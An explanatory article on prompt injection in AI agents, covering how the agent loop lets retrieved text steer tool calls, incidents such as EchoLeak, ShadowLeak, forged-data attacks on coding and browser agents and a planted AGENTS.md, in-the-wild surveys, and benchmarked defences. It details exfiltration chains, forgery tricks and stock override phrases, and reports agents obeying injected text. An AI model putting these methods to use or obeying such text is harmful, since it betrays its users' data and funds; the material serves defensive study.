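# Prompt Injection in AI Agents and the Separation of Planning, Execution and Approval

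## How AI agents work and why text they read can direct them

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model itself only produces text, but the tools let that text cause actions, such as sending an email or editing a file. Tools also bring in text from outside, such as emails, web pages and documents, many of them written by people the agent's user has never met. Prompt injection is an attack in which text in the model's input makes the agent act against the intent of its user or developer. It can be enough for the attacker to write something that the agent will later read, without breaking into any system.

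### The agent loop

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read and write in a person's email inbox and calendar. The person asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". This takes two tool calls, which are structured requests by the model for software to run a named function with given arguments. The first call runs a function that reads the calendar, with today's date as its argument. The second runs a function that sends an email, with John Doe's address and a message as its arguments.

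Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that most such agents follow. Applied to the schedule, it runs like this:

1. The software assembles the context, which means all the text the model receives at one step. It contains a system message with the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
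2. The model generates a continuation, which can be an ordinary answer or a tool call. The form of the output, typically JSON (a notation for structured data), lets the software tell which it is. In this case it is a call to read today's calendar.
3. The software runs the call. The model cannot do this itself, and Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for executing a requested call or declining to.
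4. The software appends the result, today's calendar entries, to the conversation history.
5. The software passes the whole history back to the model, which now generates a call to send the email. The software sends it, appends the confirmation and queries the model once more. This time the output is a closing sentence for the user, and the loop ends.

The user made one request, and the software queried the model three times. Each query contained everything from the earlier ones plus whatever the last tool returned.

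Costa and colleagues also write the loop as a short program. The model is a function that takes a list of messages and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or an answer. A tool is a function that takes some arguments and the current state of a datastore, such as a mailbox, and returns a result and a possibly altered datastore. The basic version of the program follows three rules. If the latest message is a user's request or a tool's result, it queries the model with the full history. If the message is a tool call, it runs the call. If the message is an answer, it stops. Because the first rule covers both user requests and tool results, the program handles a sentence from the calendar the same way as one from the user, apart from a tag on each message that names its origin.

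Suppose that an attacker wrote one of today's calendar entries, which only requires sending an invitation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count emails and calendar invitations among the ordinary means of attacking such an assistant. In the entry's description field, the attacker has written a sentence asking the assistant to do something the user never wanted. At step 4 the software copies that sentence into the history along with the dentist appointment and the team meeting. From step 5 on, it is in the context next to the user's request.

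The calendar is an example of untrusted content, meaning any text that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered. The user probably wrote most of the entries, but unless the software tracks who wrote each one, all of them have to be treated as untrusted.

### One sequence of tokens

Developers mark where text comes from. In the scheme Costa and colleagues describe, every message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and the calendar result arrives as a tool message. But the software converts the conversation into a single string before the model receives it.

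OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes a complete exchange in this serialized form, in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The exchange is one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments and symbols that a language model processes. Each message opens with a marker and a header that gives the role. A second marker comes before the content, and a third closes the message. The tool call ends with a special marker, at which the software stops generating and runs the weather function. The software then adds the weather report under a header with the function's name, opens a new assistant message and passes the entire sequence to the model again. The markers are also tokens, numbered in the same vocabulary as the words.

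An attacker cannot give a calendar entry a higher role by changing its text. OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it, so the entry arrives under a tool header. The harmony guide also ranks the roles for cases of conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A model that always followed this ranking would obey the user's request over the attacker's sentence.

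However, the ranking is only guidance to the model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's version, the Chain of Command, in which each instruction has an authority level and OpenAI instructs the model to prioritize accordingly. An operating system, by contrast, enforces file permissions in code, and a program without the right permission gets an error. No code performs a comparable check between the tokens of a tool message and the model's next output. Developers train models to respect the ranking, which makes them more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

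Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how role tags affect models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to predict the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probe still classed text that sounded like a user's as user text, giving the user role a probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and the tool role never more than 20 percent. If the tag alone determined the role, the probe should have classed nearly all of this text as tool output. In one model, the relabelling lowered the user probability only from 88.2 to 85.2 percent.

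Ye and colleagues tested four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work, so the exact percentages may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. A probe also measures a model's internal state, which is only indirect evidence of what the agent will do. Still, the result suggests that a role tag is one cue among several rather than a firm barrier, and an attacker controls most of the other cues, including style and wording.

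### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The first widely noticed examples involved no agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a GPT-3 prompt for translating text into French went wrong if the text to be translated told the model to disregard the translation request and output something else. The model output the something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name and explained why the trick mattered: developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a stranger typed. (A company called Preamble had disclosed the problem privately that May, as it recounts in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).)

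In these early cases the attacker was the person typing, which is direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the agent retrieves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named it in *Not what you've signed up for*, observing that everyone had until then assumed an attacker would need access to the model. Once an application fetches web pages or opens emails, an attacker can reach other people's systems remotely by planting text where the application is likely to find it. The paper compares processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. Some of the delivery routes it lists are passive, such as placing text on a public web page or in a code repository, where it stays until a query retrieves it. An attacker can also email text to a target, and can hide it from human readers, for instance inside an image.

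The attack on the schedule assistant is indirect. Direct attacks hardly matter for an assistant like this one, because it acts with the same access as its user. A third party has much to gain from tricking it, but the user has nothing to gain, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note. Costa and colleagues make the same assumption in their threat model. They trust the user's messages, the system message and the tool descriptions, and assume that the adversary can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

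The boundary is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website secretly adds text to a passage that a visitor copies and then pastes into a chatbot. The added words arrive in the user's own message, although the user did not write them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction and call everything prompt injection. It seems worth keeping for agents, because it identifies the victim.

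Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. His definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the attacks by what the attacker is trying to defeat. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety filters built into a model, typically so that the person typing can obtain something the model would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection targets an application, and Willison uses the term only when the attack depends on joining trusted and untrusted text. A safety filter may find nothing to block in the attacker's sentence in the calendar, because forwarding an email is a normal thing for an assistant to do. It is wrong here only because the user did not ask for it, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests could still do it.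 Willison's usage is not universal. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* says that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack that web developers have known for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining the first part of a command, whatever a visitor typed into the username box, and the rest of the command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by their own command can end the username early and make the database run that command. The database then treats the visitor's data as an instruction, much as an AI assistant does when a calendar entry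 redirects it.

Parameterized queries solve this problem. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database treats the username only as a value, so no string can change what the command does.

Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for the instructions and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted a separate "instruction" and "input", and that injections in the input still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture of language models at the time.

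Separating inputs into two slots in an interface achieves little if the model handles both in the same way. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies this as the difficulty. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data as different operations, but a language model has only one operation, which is predicting the next token from all the text so far. Data can't simply be kept out of that operation, because a model that summarizes a calendar entry has to let the entry's words shape its output, or the summary will be useless. A database, by contrast, can look up a username without interpreting it. The same computation that produces the summary also produces the agent's next tool call.

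Escaping, an older and weaker defence against SQL injection, works no better for prompts. A program escapes its input by marking special characters so that the database treats them as plain text. Goodside tried a rough equivalent soon after his first examples, putting the text for translation inside quotation marks in a fixed format. Another user, Brian Mastenbrook, found an input that appeared to defeat it. English has no equivalent of SQL's short list of characters to watch for, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter for known phrases.

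He concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterized queries eliminated SQL injection in programs that use them. He thinks comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a similar fix. His argument concerns the model itself, though. The software around the model can still keep values separate from commands and refuse to run a call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design of that software may keep an agent secure even if the model remains vulnerable.

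### Three older ideas from computer security

David C would replace the comparison with the confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. The attacker who wrote the calendar entry has no right to send email from the user's account, but the assistant does. If the entry steers the assistant, the email goes out with the user's permission and passes every check on the mail server. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by having it test each request against the permissions of whoever made it. An agent would first have to establish who wrote each part of its context, and role markers do not guarantee that. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

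Least privilege is the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that sends out schedules does not need permission to delete emails, and without that permission, no calendar entry can make it delete them. The principle does not make injections less common, but it limits the damage they can do. David C reports a stricter version from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party supplied the text it is processing. Taken literally, this would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the email to John Doe, because the assistant has to read the calendar before it can write the message.

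In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege and a related principle, separation of privilege. Separation of privilege requires two independent parties to agree before something sensitive can happen, as with a safe-deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. In the assistant's case, the model could propose the email, but a person or another system would have to approve it before the software sent it. How much protection this adds depends on how independent the two parties are. If the calendar entry can mislead the second party as easily as the first, the extra approval adds little protection.

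## How an injected instruction becomes an action

Suppose that the attacker, in the calendar entry, asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives almost the same example. Anyone who holds such an email can often take over the account it belongs to. The attack has to get through five stages:

1. The attacker places the text. The entry then sits in the calendar without doing anything.
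2. The agent retrieves it when the user asks for the schedule. The attacker can't choose when this happens, and it may never happen.
3. The model treats the sentence as part of its task. Thanks to the models' training, many attacks end here.
4. The model generates a tool call. In this case it generates one call to search the mailbox and another to send an email, both of them ordinary actions for this assistant.
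5. The effect reaches the outside world. The mail server delivers the email, and nobody can take it back. The assistant then sends John Doe the schedule as well, and the user may notice nothing.

A warning that comes after stage 4 may be too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, a commercial agent, with a Gmail account connected. When the researchers emailed Manus a hidden instruction, it recognized the instruction as malicious and alerted the owner. They then sent a small, harmless program disguised in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently tried only to decode the text, but decoding it ran the program on the server before Manus raised the alert. The flaw no longer exists.

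Stage 3 can also go wrong without any change of plan. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep working across many requests, separates attacks on control flow from attacks on data flow. In a control-flow attack, the injected text affects which tools run and in what order, as with the forwarded password-reset emails. In a data-flow attack, the agent carries out the steps the user intended, but with a value the attacker supplied. For example, an attacker who supplies only an account number, without any instruction, may cause an agent to pay an invoice into the wrong bank account.

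### Where the text gets in

Email and calendar invitations are the most direct route, since the attacker needs only an address. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the company Menlo, which found that 36 percent of consumers have given agents access to their email, 27 percent to their calendars and 20 percent to their financial accounts.

An attacker who puts instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but one page can reach many agents. The attacker doesn't need to own the site, because product reviews and forum comments also end up in the agent's context. Similarly, anyone can report a problem or propose a change in a public software project, and coding agents read these contributions on machines where they can run commands. Some projects contain files of instructions meant for agents, and an attacker who can plant such a file doesn't have to disguise it as something else.

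Injected instructions can also arrive through tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook. These descriptions are part of the model's context, so whoever writes one writes part of the model's input. Costa and colleagues trust them, which is reasonable if the developer wrote them all, but less so if users install tools made by strangers. Willison worries about this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that ESET, a security company, examined 900,000 publicly available "skills", which are small components that people can add to their agents. ESET found tens of thousands that looked suspicious and thousands that were plainly malicious, though a malicious skill need not involve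 prompt injection.

Finally, some agents save notes for later sessions. If the attacker's sentence gets into those notes, the software will put it back into the context next week, even if the user has deleted the invitation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among the attacks that four research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

### What attackers want

Researchers most often demonstrate attacks that steal data, known as exfiltration. In a modest example from *MobileProbe* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, the user asks the agent to reply to an email to confirm a meeting. A passage in the email claims that the sender's phone number has changed and requests a confirmation by text message too. If the attack works, the agent answers the email properly and also texts the time of the meeting to the attacker.

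A second aim is to cause an unauthorized action, such as a payment or a deletion. In another *MobileProbe* case, the user wants one set of temporary tattoos, but a promotional message planted in the product description leads the agent to order two.

Attackers may also want to distort the agent's answers. The calendar entry could make the assistant leave a meeting out of John Doe's schedule. This requires no powerful tools, so even a program that only summarizes web pages is exposed. The remaining aim is denial of service, which means making the agent useless for the task. The attacker might get it to refuse or to fill its answer with nonsense.

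### The lethal trifecta

Exfiltration depends on a combination of three abilities, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out. The schedule assistant has all three because it can access a mailbox, read a calendar that strangers can write in, and send email.

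To cut off private data, the developer would first have to remove the assistant's access to the mailbox. The assistant then couldn't find password-reset emails, whatever the calendar entry contained. But it could still send the attacker today's schedule, because the calendar is also private. The developer can limit this part of the trifecta but can't eliminate it without giving up the task.

The developer could instead remove untrusted content by showing the model only entries the user created. The attacker's sentence would then never reach the context, which would prevent all four kinds of harm, not just theft. However, John Doe's schedule would leave out meetings that other people arranged, which are most meetings in many offices.

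The easiest change is to restrict who the assistant can email. If the software allows it to email only John Doe, the model may still follow the injected instruction and search the mailbox, but it can't send the results to the attacker. At worst, the email gives John Doe someone else's password-reset link. The calendar entry can still distort the schedule, and it can cause the assistant to delete meetings if the assistant has that ability.

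The ways data can leave an agent are hard to count, however. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data, including one that loads an image or shows the user a link. To load an image, a program sends the image's address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. He lists fourteen products and features in which people had demonstrated such theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes worked without making the models any better at ignoring injected instructions. They also depend on a vendor controlling the whole product, which no one does when users combine tools themselves. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP tool, which could read public issues, read private code and publish changes,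 and so contained the whole trifecta.

The trifecta is a test for theft only. An agent that can delete files needs neither private data nor an exit to do damage.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security built a working attack on it called EchoLeak, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. The attacker has no access to the victim's organization and can only send an employee an email. Copilot can't send email, so the attacker needs another way to get data out, and Microsoft had defended against each of the obvious ones.

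1. The attacker sends an email with instructions to gather confidential material. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the attacker words these as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier misses them. The attacker also asks for the email to go unmentioned in any answer, supposedly for compliance reasons.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents, so that both are now in the same context.
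3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it recognized only the most common way of writing them, and the attacker has specified a different one. If the attack stopped here, the employee would still have to click the link.
4. The attacker therefore asks for an image instead. The chat window loads images automatically, without a click.
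5. The chat window accepts images only from approved domains, which ought to block the attacker's server. But one of those domains hosts a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address given to it. The attacker routes the image through that service, which passes the request, and the data in it, on to the attacker.

The employee sees at most what looks like a broken image. The model never makes a tool call to send anything. It writes an answer, and the chat window sends the data when it displays that answer. A developer who checked only Copilot's list of tools for ways data could leave would have missed this one.

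Aim reported the problem privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which someone weaponized a prompt injection to extract data from a production system. Aim only demonstrated the theft, and Willison's list contains a number of earlier demonstrations. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of them, a flaw in the same product discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link for the data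 to leave, while EchoLeak required no click.

ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, followed within months. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email led the agent to look for sensitive messages, put what it found into a web address, and visit that address. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the visit might leave no trace in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and the fix came in early August. There is again no sign of a campaign against real victims.

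### Agent data injection

In all of these incidents, the attacker wrote instructions, however well disguised. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that instead falsify facts the agent relies on and contain no instruction to abandon the user's task.

When an email tool returns a message, the result mixes data from different sources. The email service supplies the sender's address, so the model has some reason to rely on it, but the sender writes the subject and body, which could contain anything. In JSON, only punctuation such as quotation marks, colons and braces separates the two. An attacker can write a body that includes what looks like the end of one email and the start of another, with a trusted colleague's address in the sender field. An ordinary program still reads this as one email, because the tool marks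 the attacker's quotation marks as plain text. A language model applies the format's rules less strictly and often mistakes the forgery for a second, genuine email.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a pair of formulas. The model is a function of the instructions I and the agent's data, which consist of a trusted part T and an untrusted part U. The attacker can only add text A to the untrusted part, written U + A here. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model's output is nearly the same as if the attacker's text had been among the instructions:

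LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

Agent data injection succeeds when the output is nearly the same as if the text had been among the trusted data:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

In the second formula, the instructions are unchanged, so the agent still does what the user asked, but with false information. Suppose the user tells the schedule assistant to accept any meeting that John Doe has proposed for today. An attacker could put a forged invitation, with John Doe as the organizer, in the description of a real one. The assistant would accept the forged invitation because it would appear to match the user's request.

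Choi and colleagues carried out three attacks of this type on real products. Browser agents typically receive a web page as a list of numbered elements. The attacker writes a product review containing what looks like a "Read More" button, labeled with the number of the shop's "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent clicks to see more and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that the attacker can't predict.

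Both of the other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended, but a stranger has posted a comment that contains a forged maintainer comment with a malicious command. In the other, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change includes a forged record of the agent fetching the code, with a harmless version in place of the real one. The agent reviews the harmless version and merges the real one. All three agents asked for the user's approval before acting, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the forged data.

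Choi and colleagues tested such forgeries on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Forged data succeeded in 49.1 percent of 108 attacks, while conventional injected instructions succeeded in 0.2 percent of 935. A filter trained to detect injections caught about a third of the conventional attacks and none of the forgeries. In separate tests on six models, the forged punctuation didn't have to be correct. Curly quotation marks worked about as well as straight ones, and dollar signs worked nearly as well.

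The gap between 49.1 and 0.2 percent probably overstates how much safer agents are against injected instructions than against forgeries. The 935 instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark, so developers have had time to train against attacks like them, whereas the forgeries were new. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and later models may do better. But the attacks on the six products don't depend on this comparison, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

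### Attempts in the wild

Researchers carried out all of the attacks above to show that they were possible. To find out what other people are trying, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It used software to find typical injection phrases and its Gemini model to assess whether each was out of place on its page, and people then checked the results. Most of the matches came from articles explaining prompt injection. The rest included pranks, hints to AI summarizers, and attempts to get a business recommended or keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google saw little use of the techniques researchers published in 2025.

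Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent. Google doesn't say how many detections there were in this category, so the increase could be from a very small number.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give numbers. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, added results from two services that scan internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted them by aim, and one injection could fall under several:

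| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by getting them to produce junk | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 |
| Improving a reputation, such as a product's or a job candidate's | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

A further 2,632 had no clear purpose beyond overriding the model's instructions. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had placed about four fifths of the injections on their own sites. Much of this looks like an effort to deter unwanted visitors rather than crime. The injections also rarely worked. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize affected pages, compliance was highest among smaller models reading plain text, at 8 percent. It was around 1 percent or less when the page's structure was preserved.

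Sewani is more pessimistic in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, taking ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites as proof that attackers are actively weaponizing prompt injection. Sewani also takes the wording shared between sites as a sign of organized tools. The most alarming example contains complete directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others aim to delete what seems to be a backup folder, obtain a secret key or divert donations. Most are invisible to human visitors, for example because they are in the page's code or in a tiny, transparent font.

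The examples don't support this very well. Sewani names no victim or completed payment. One author wanted a poem about corn, another wanted the word "cows" repeated, and the text about the secret key mentions a "flag", which is what players look for in hacking competitions. Shared wording is also weak evidence of organization, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of their cases, including the defensive ones.

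All three searches relied on stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed forged data and the EchoLeak email, which read like office correspondence. They also covered only the web, not inboxes. They are good evidence about amateurs but would probably miss a careful attacker.

Later reports describe more purposeful attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. According to Rescana, another security company, these sites target agents trying to fix a software error. The hidden text contains instructions to buy a fake licence key for about three dollars or send a small amount of cryptocurrency. Several models complied in tests.

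Proofpoint has found injection tools for sale on criminal forums and describes the tools as still experimental. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they cost $150 a month and hide commands in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Proofpoint also mentions a scam page, discovered by the research group Unit 42, containing text meant to get it past AI systems that review advertisements.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer, in a case published that October. AGENTS.md is a standard name for a file of instructions to coding agents, and a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's permission. The planted file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious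 package. Forever's software stopped the attack, and nobody knows how the file got there. In the company's own tests, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, Codex complied in more than 90 percent of attempts. It first changed its settings for the whole computer, so that every later session would also run the attacker's command.

Prompt injection has caused real damage in at least one case. Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI bot to sort users' problem reports on GitHub. AgentWiki, citing a March 2026 post by Willison, recounts that someone put an injection in the title of a report. The bot had access to secrets, read text from strangers and could run commands, so the whole trifecta was in place. The attacker used the bot to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software on npm, a public library of code packages, and a malicious release followed.

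## Training and filtering against injections, and how often attacks still succeed

In the attack on the schedule assistant, the outcome depends mostly on stage 3, where the model either treats the planted sentence as part of its task or ignores it. Developers try to keep the model from following the sentence by changing its prompt or training, or by screening text before the model reads it. These defences make a harmful tool call less likely but don't rule it out. Their protection depends on how large the remaining risk is and how hard the attacker tries.

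### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers usually report two numbers for an agent. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Neither number means much alone, because an assistant that refuses to open the calendar won't be hijacked by a malicious invitation in it but also can't do legitimate tasks such as sending someone the schedule.

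AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, scores both. Choi and colleagues used its simulated tasks for their forgery tests. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) used it to compare defences on three open models. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. In a typical task, the agent has to schedule a meeting or email a manager, using tools that read and change simulated mailboxes, files and accounts.

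The test software first gives the agent each task without an attack, and the share of tasks the agent completes is its benign utility. The software then inserts an attacker's instruction into a tool's output and runs the task again. It checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task (utility under attack) and whether it ran the attacker's tool call or exposed private data (attack success). An agent that sends John Doe his schedule and also forwards the password-reset emails counts toward both measures.

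Without attacks, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b completed 62 percent of the tasks. Under the most effective of three stock attacks, it completed 56 percent and carried out the attacker's instruction in 26 percent of cases. A defence should reduce how often the attacker succeeds without reducing the share of tasks the model completes, with or without an attack.

### Marking untrusted text

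The simplest defences only change the prompt. In spotlighting, the developer puts delimiters around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. Goodside's quotation marks were an early attempt at the same thing. Another technique, often called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the last instruction in the context is the user's.

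Delimiters lowered the attack success rate on gpt-oss-120b from 26 to 23 percent, and repeating the user's request lowered it to 15 percent. Both techniques raised benign utility to around 70 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the extra emphasis on the user's instructions, which helps a model that doesn't follow them very reliably. Both lowered utility by a few points on qwen3-32b, which already completed 84 percent of the tasks. The weak effect on attacks fits what Ye and colleagues found about role tags, since a delimiter is only one more cue among those that influence the model.

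### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train the model to treat text differently according to its source. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy", and it underlies the ranking of roles described earlier. The training conversations contain conflicts, such as a tool result that contradicts the user, and the training favours the response the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. The model has to learn which instructions conflict with the user's wishes rather than disregard every instruction in a document, because users sometimes want an agent to follow one, for example when they ask it to install a program as its manual describes.

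StruQ, by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, comes closer to the two slots that Willison hoped for. It introduces a separator reserved for data and fine-tunes the model to take instructions only from the text before that separator. However, the model learns this separation through training, and no software enforces it.

SecAlign, from the same group, uses preference training. Each training example contains an input with an injection and two possible responses. In the calendar case, the good response would be a call to email John Doe, and the bad one would be a call to search the mailbox for password resets. Ordinary fine-tuning would only make the good response more likely. Preference training makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. In its usual form, it increases this quantity, where P is the probability the model gives a response during training and P₀ is the probability before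 training:

log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))

The comparison with P₀ keeps the model's behaviour from changing so much that it becomes less useful. Attacks on a later version, Meta SecAlign, reportedly succeeded 2 percent of the time on AgentDojo.

All this training relies on examples of attacks, and a model that has learned to resist those may still fail on new ones. OpenAI now generates new examples automatically with GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, including vulnerability to injections (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI then trains its new models against GPT-Red's attacks. Research on image classifiers gives this approach some support. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that training on a fixed set of attacks didn't make those classifiers robust, but generating new attacks during training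 did, at least for the kinds of attack the training included.

### Scanning what the agent reads

A classifier, or detector, is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software withholds the text from the agent. Most detectors that researchers have tested are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Developers like detectors because they can add one to an existing agent without changing its main model.

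A higher detection threshold lets through more harmless tool results, but also more attacks. With a detector from the company Protect AI, the success rate of attacks on gpt-oss-120b fell from 26 to 4 percent, but benign utility fell from 62 to 39 percent for that model and from 84 to 37 percent for qwen3-32b. The detector presumably withheld many harmless tool results that the agent needed. Detectors can also miss text with nothing suspicious in it, such as the EchoLeak email or the plausible false claims in Choi and colleagues' forged data.

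Two other detectors look for an injection's effects instead of its wording. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails, the text has probably redirected it, and Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. Summarizing shouldn't require actions such as sending an email, so if both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user.

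### Parsing tool results down to the needed fields

Tools often return more than the agent needs. To email John Doe, the assistant needs his address, but the contacts tool may also return his phone number, a description and a comments field. Yu and colleagues try to discard everything else before it reaches the agent:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the software asks a language model what data it expects back, what format the data should have and what limits the values should satisfy. An email address has to look like one, for instance, and an age should be between 0 and 120.
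2. The software runs the tool.
3. A language model extracts the data that meet the specification, and the agent sees only those.

For the schedule, this might leave only the meeting times and titles. The attacker's sentence was in a description field, so it would never enter the agent's context.

This doesn't help when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email the user wants summarized. For these cases, Yu and colleagues add a second step. They show the text to a language model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, they ask the model to remove whatever caused the call.

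The table gives their results for gpt-oss-120b under the most effective attack. "Tool filter" is another existing defence, in which a language model selects in advance the tools a task requires, so an injection can't use the others.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 56% | 26% |
| Delimiters | 70% | 59% | 23% |
| Repeating the request | 69% | 66% | 15% |
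| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 31% | 4% |
| Tool filter | 65% | 57% | 6% |
| Parsing, then tool-call check | 48% | 52% | 0.5% |
| Tool-call check, then parsing | 44% | 50% | 0.3% |

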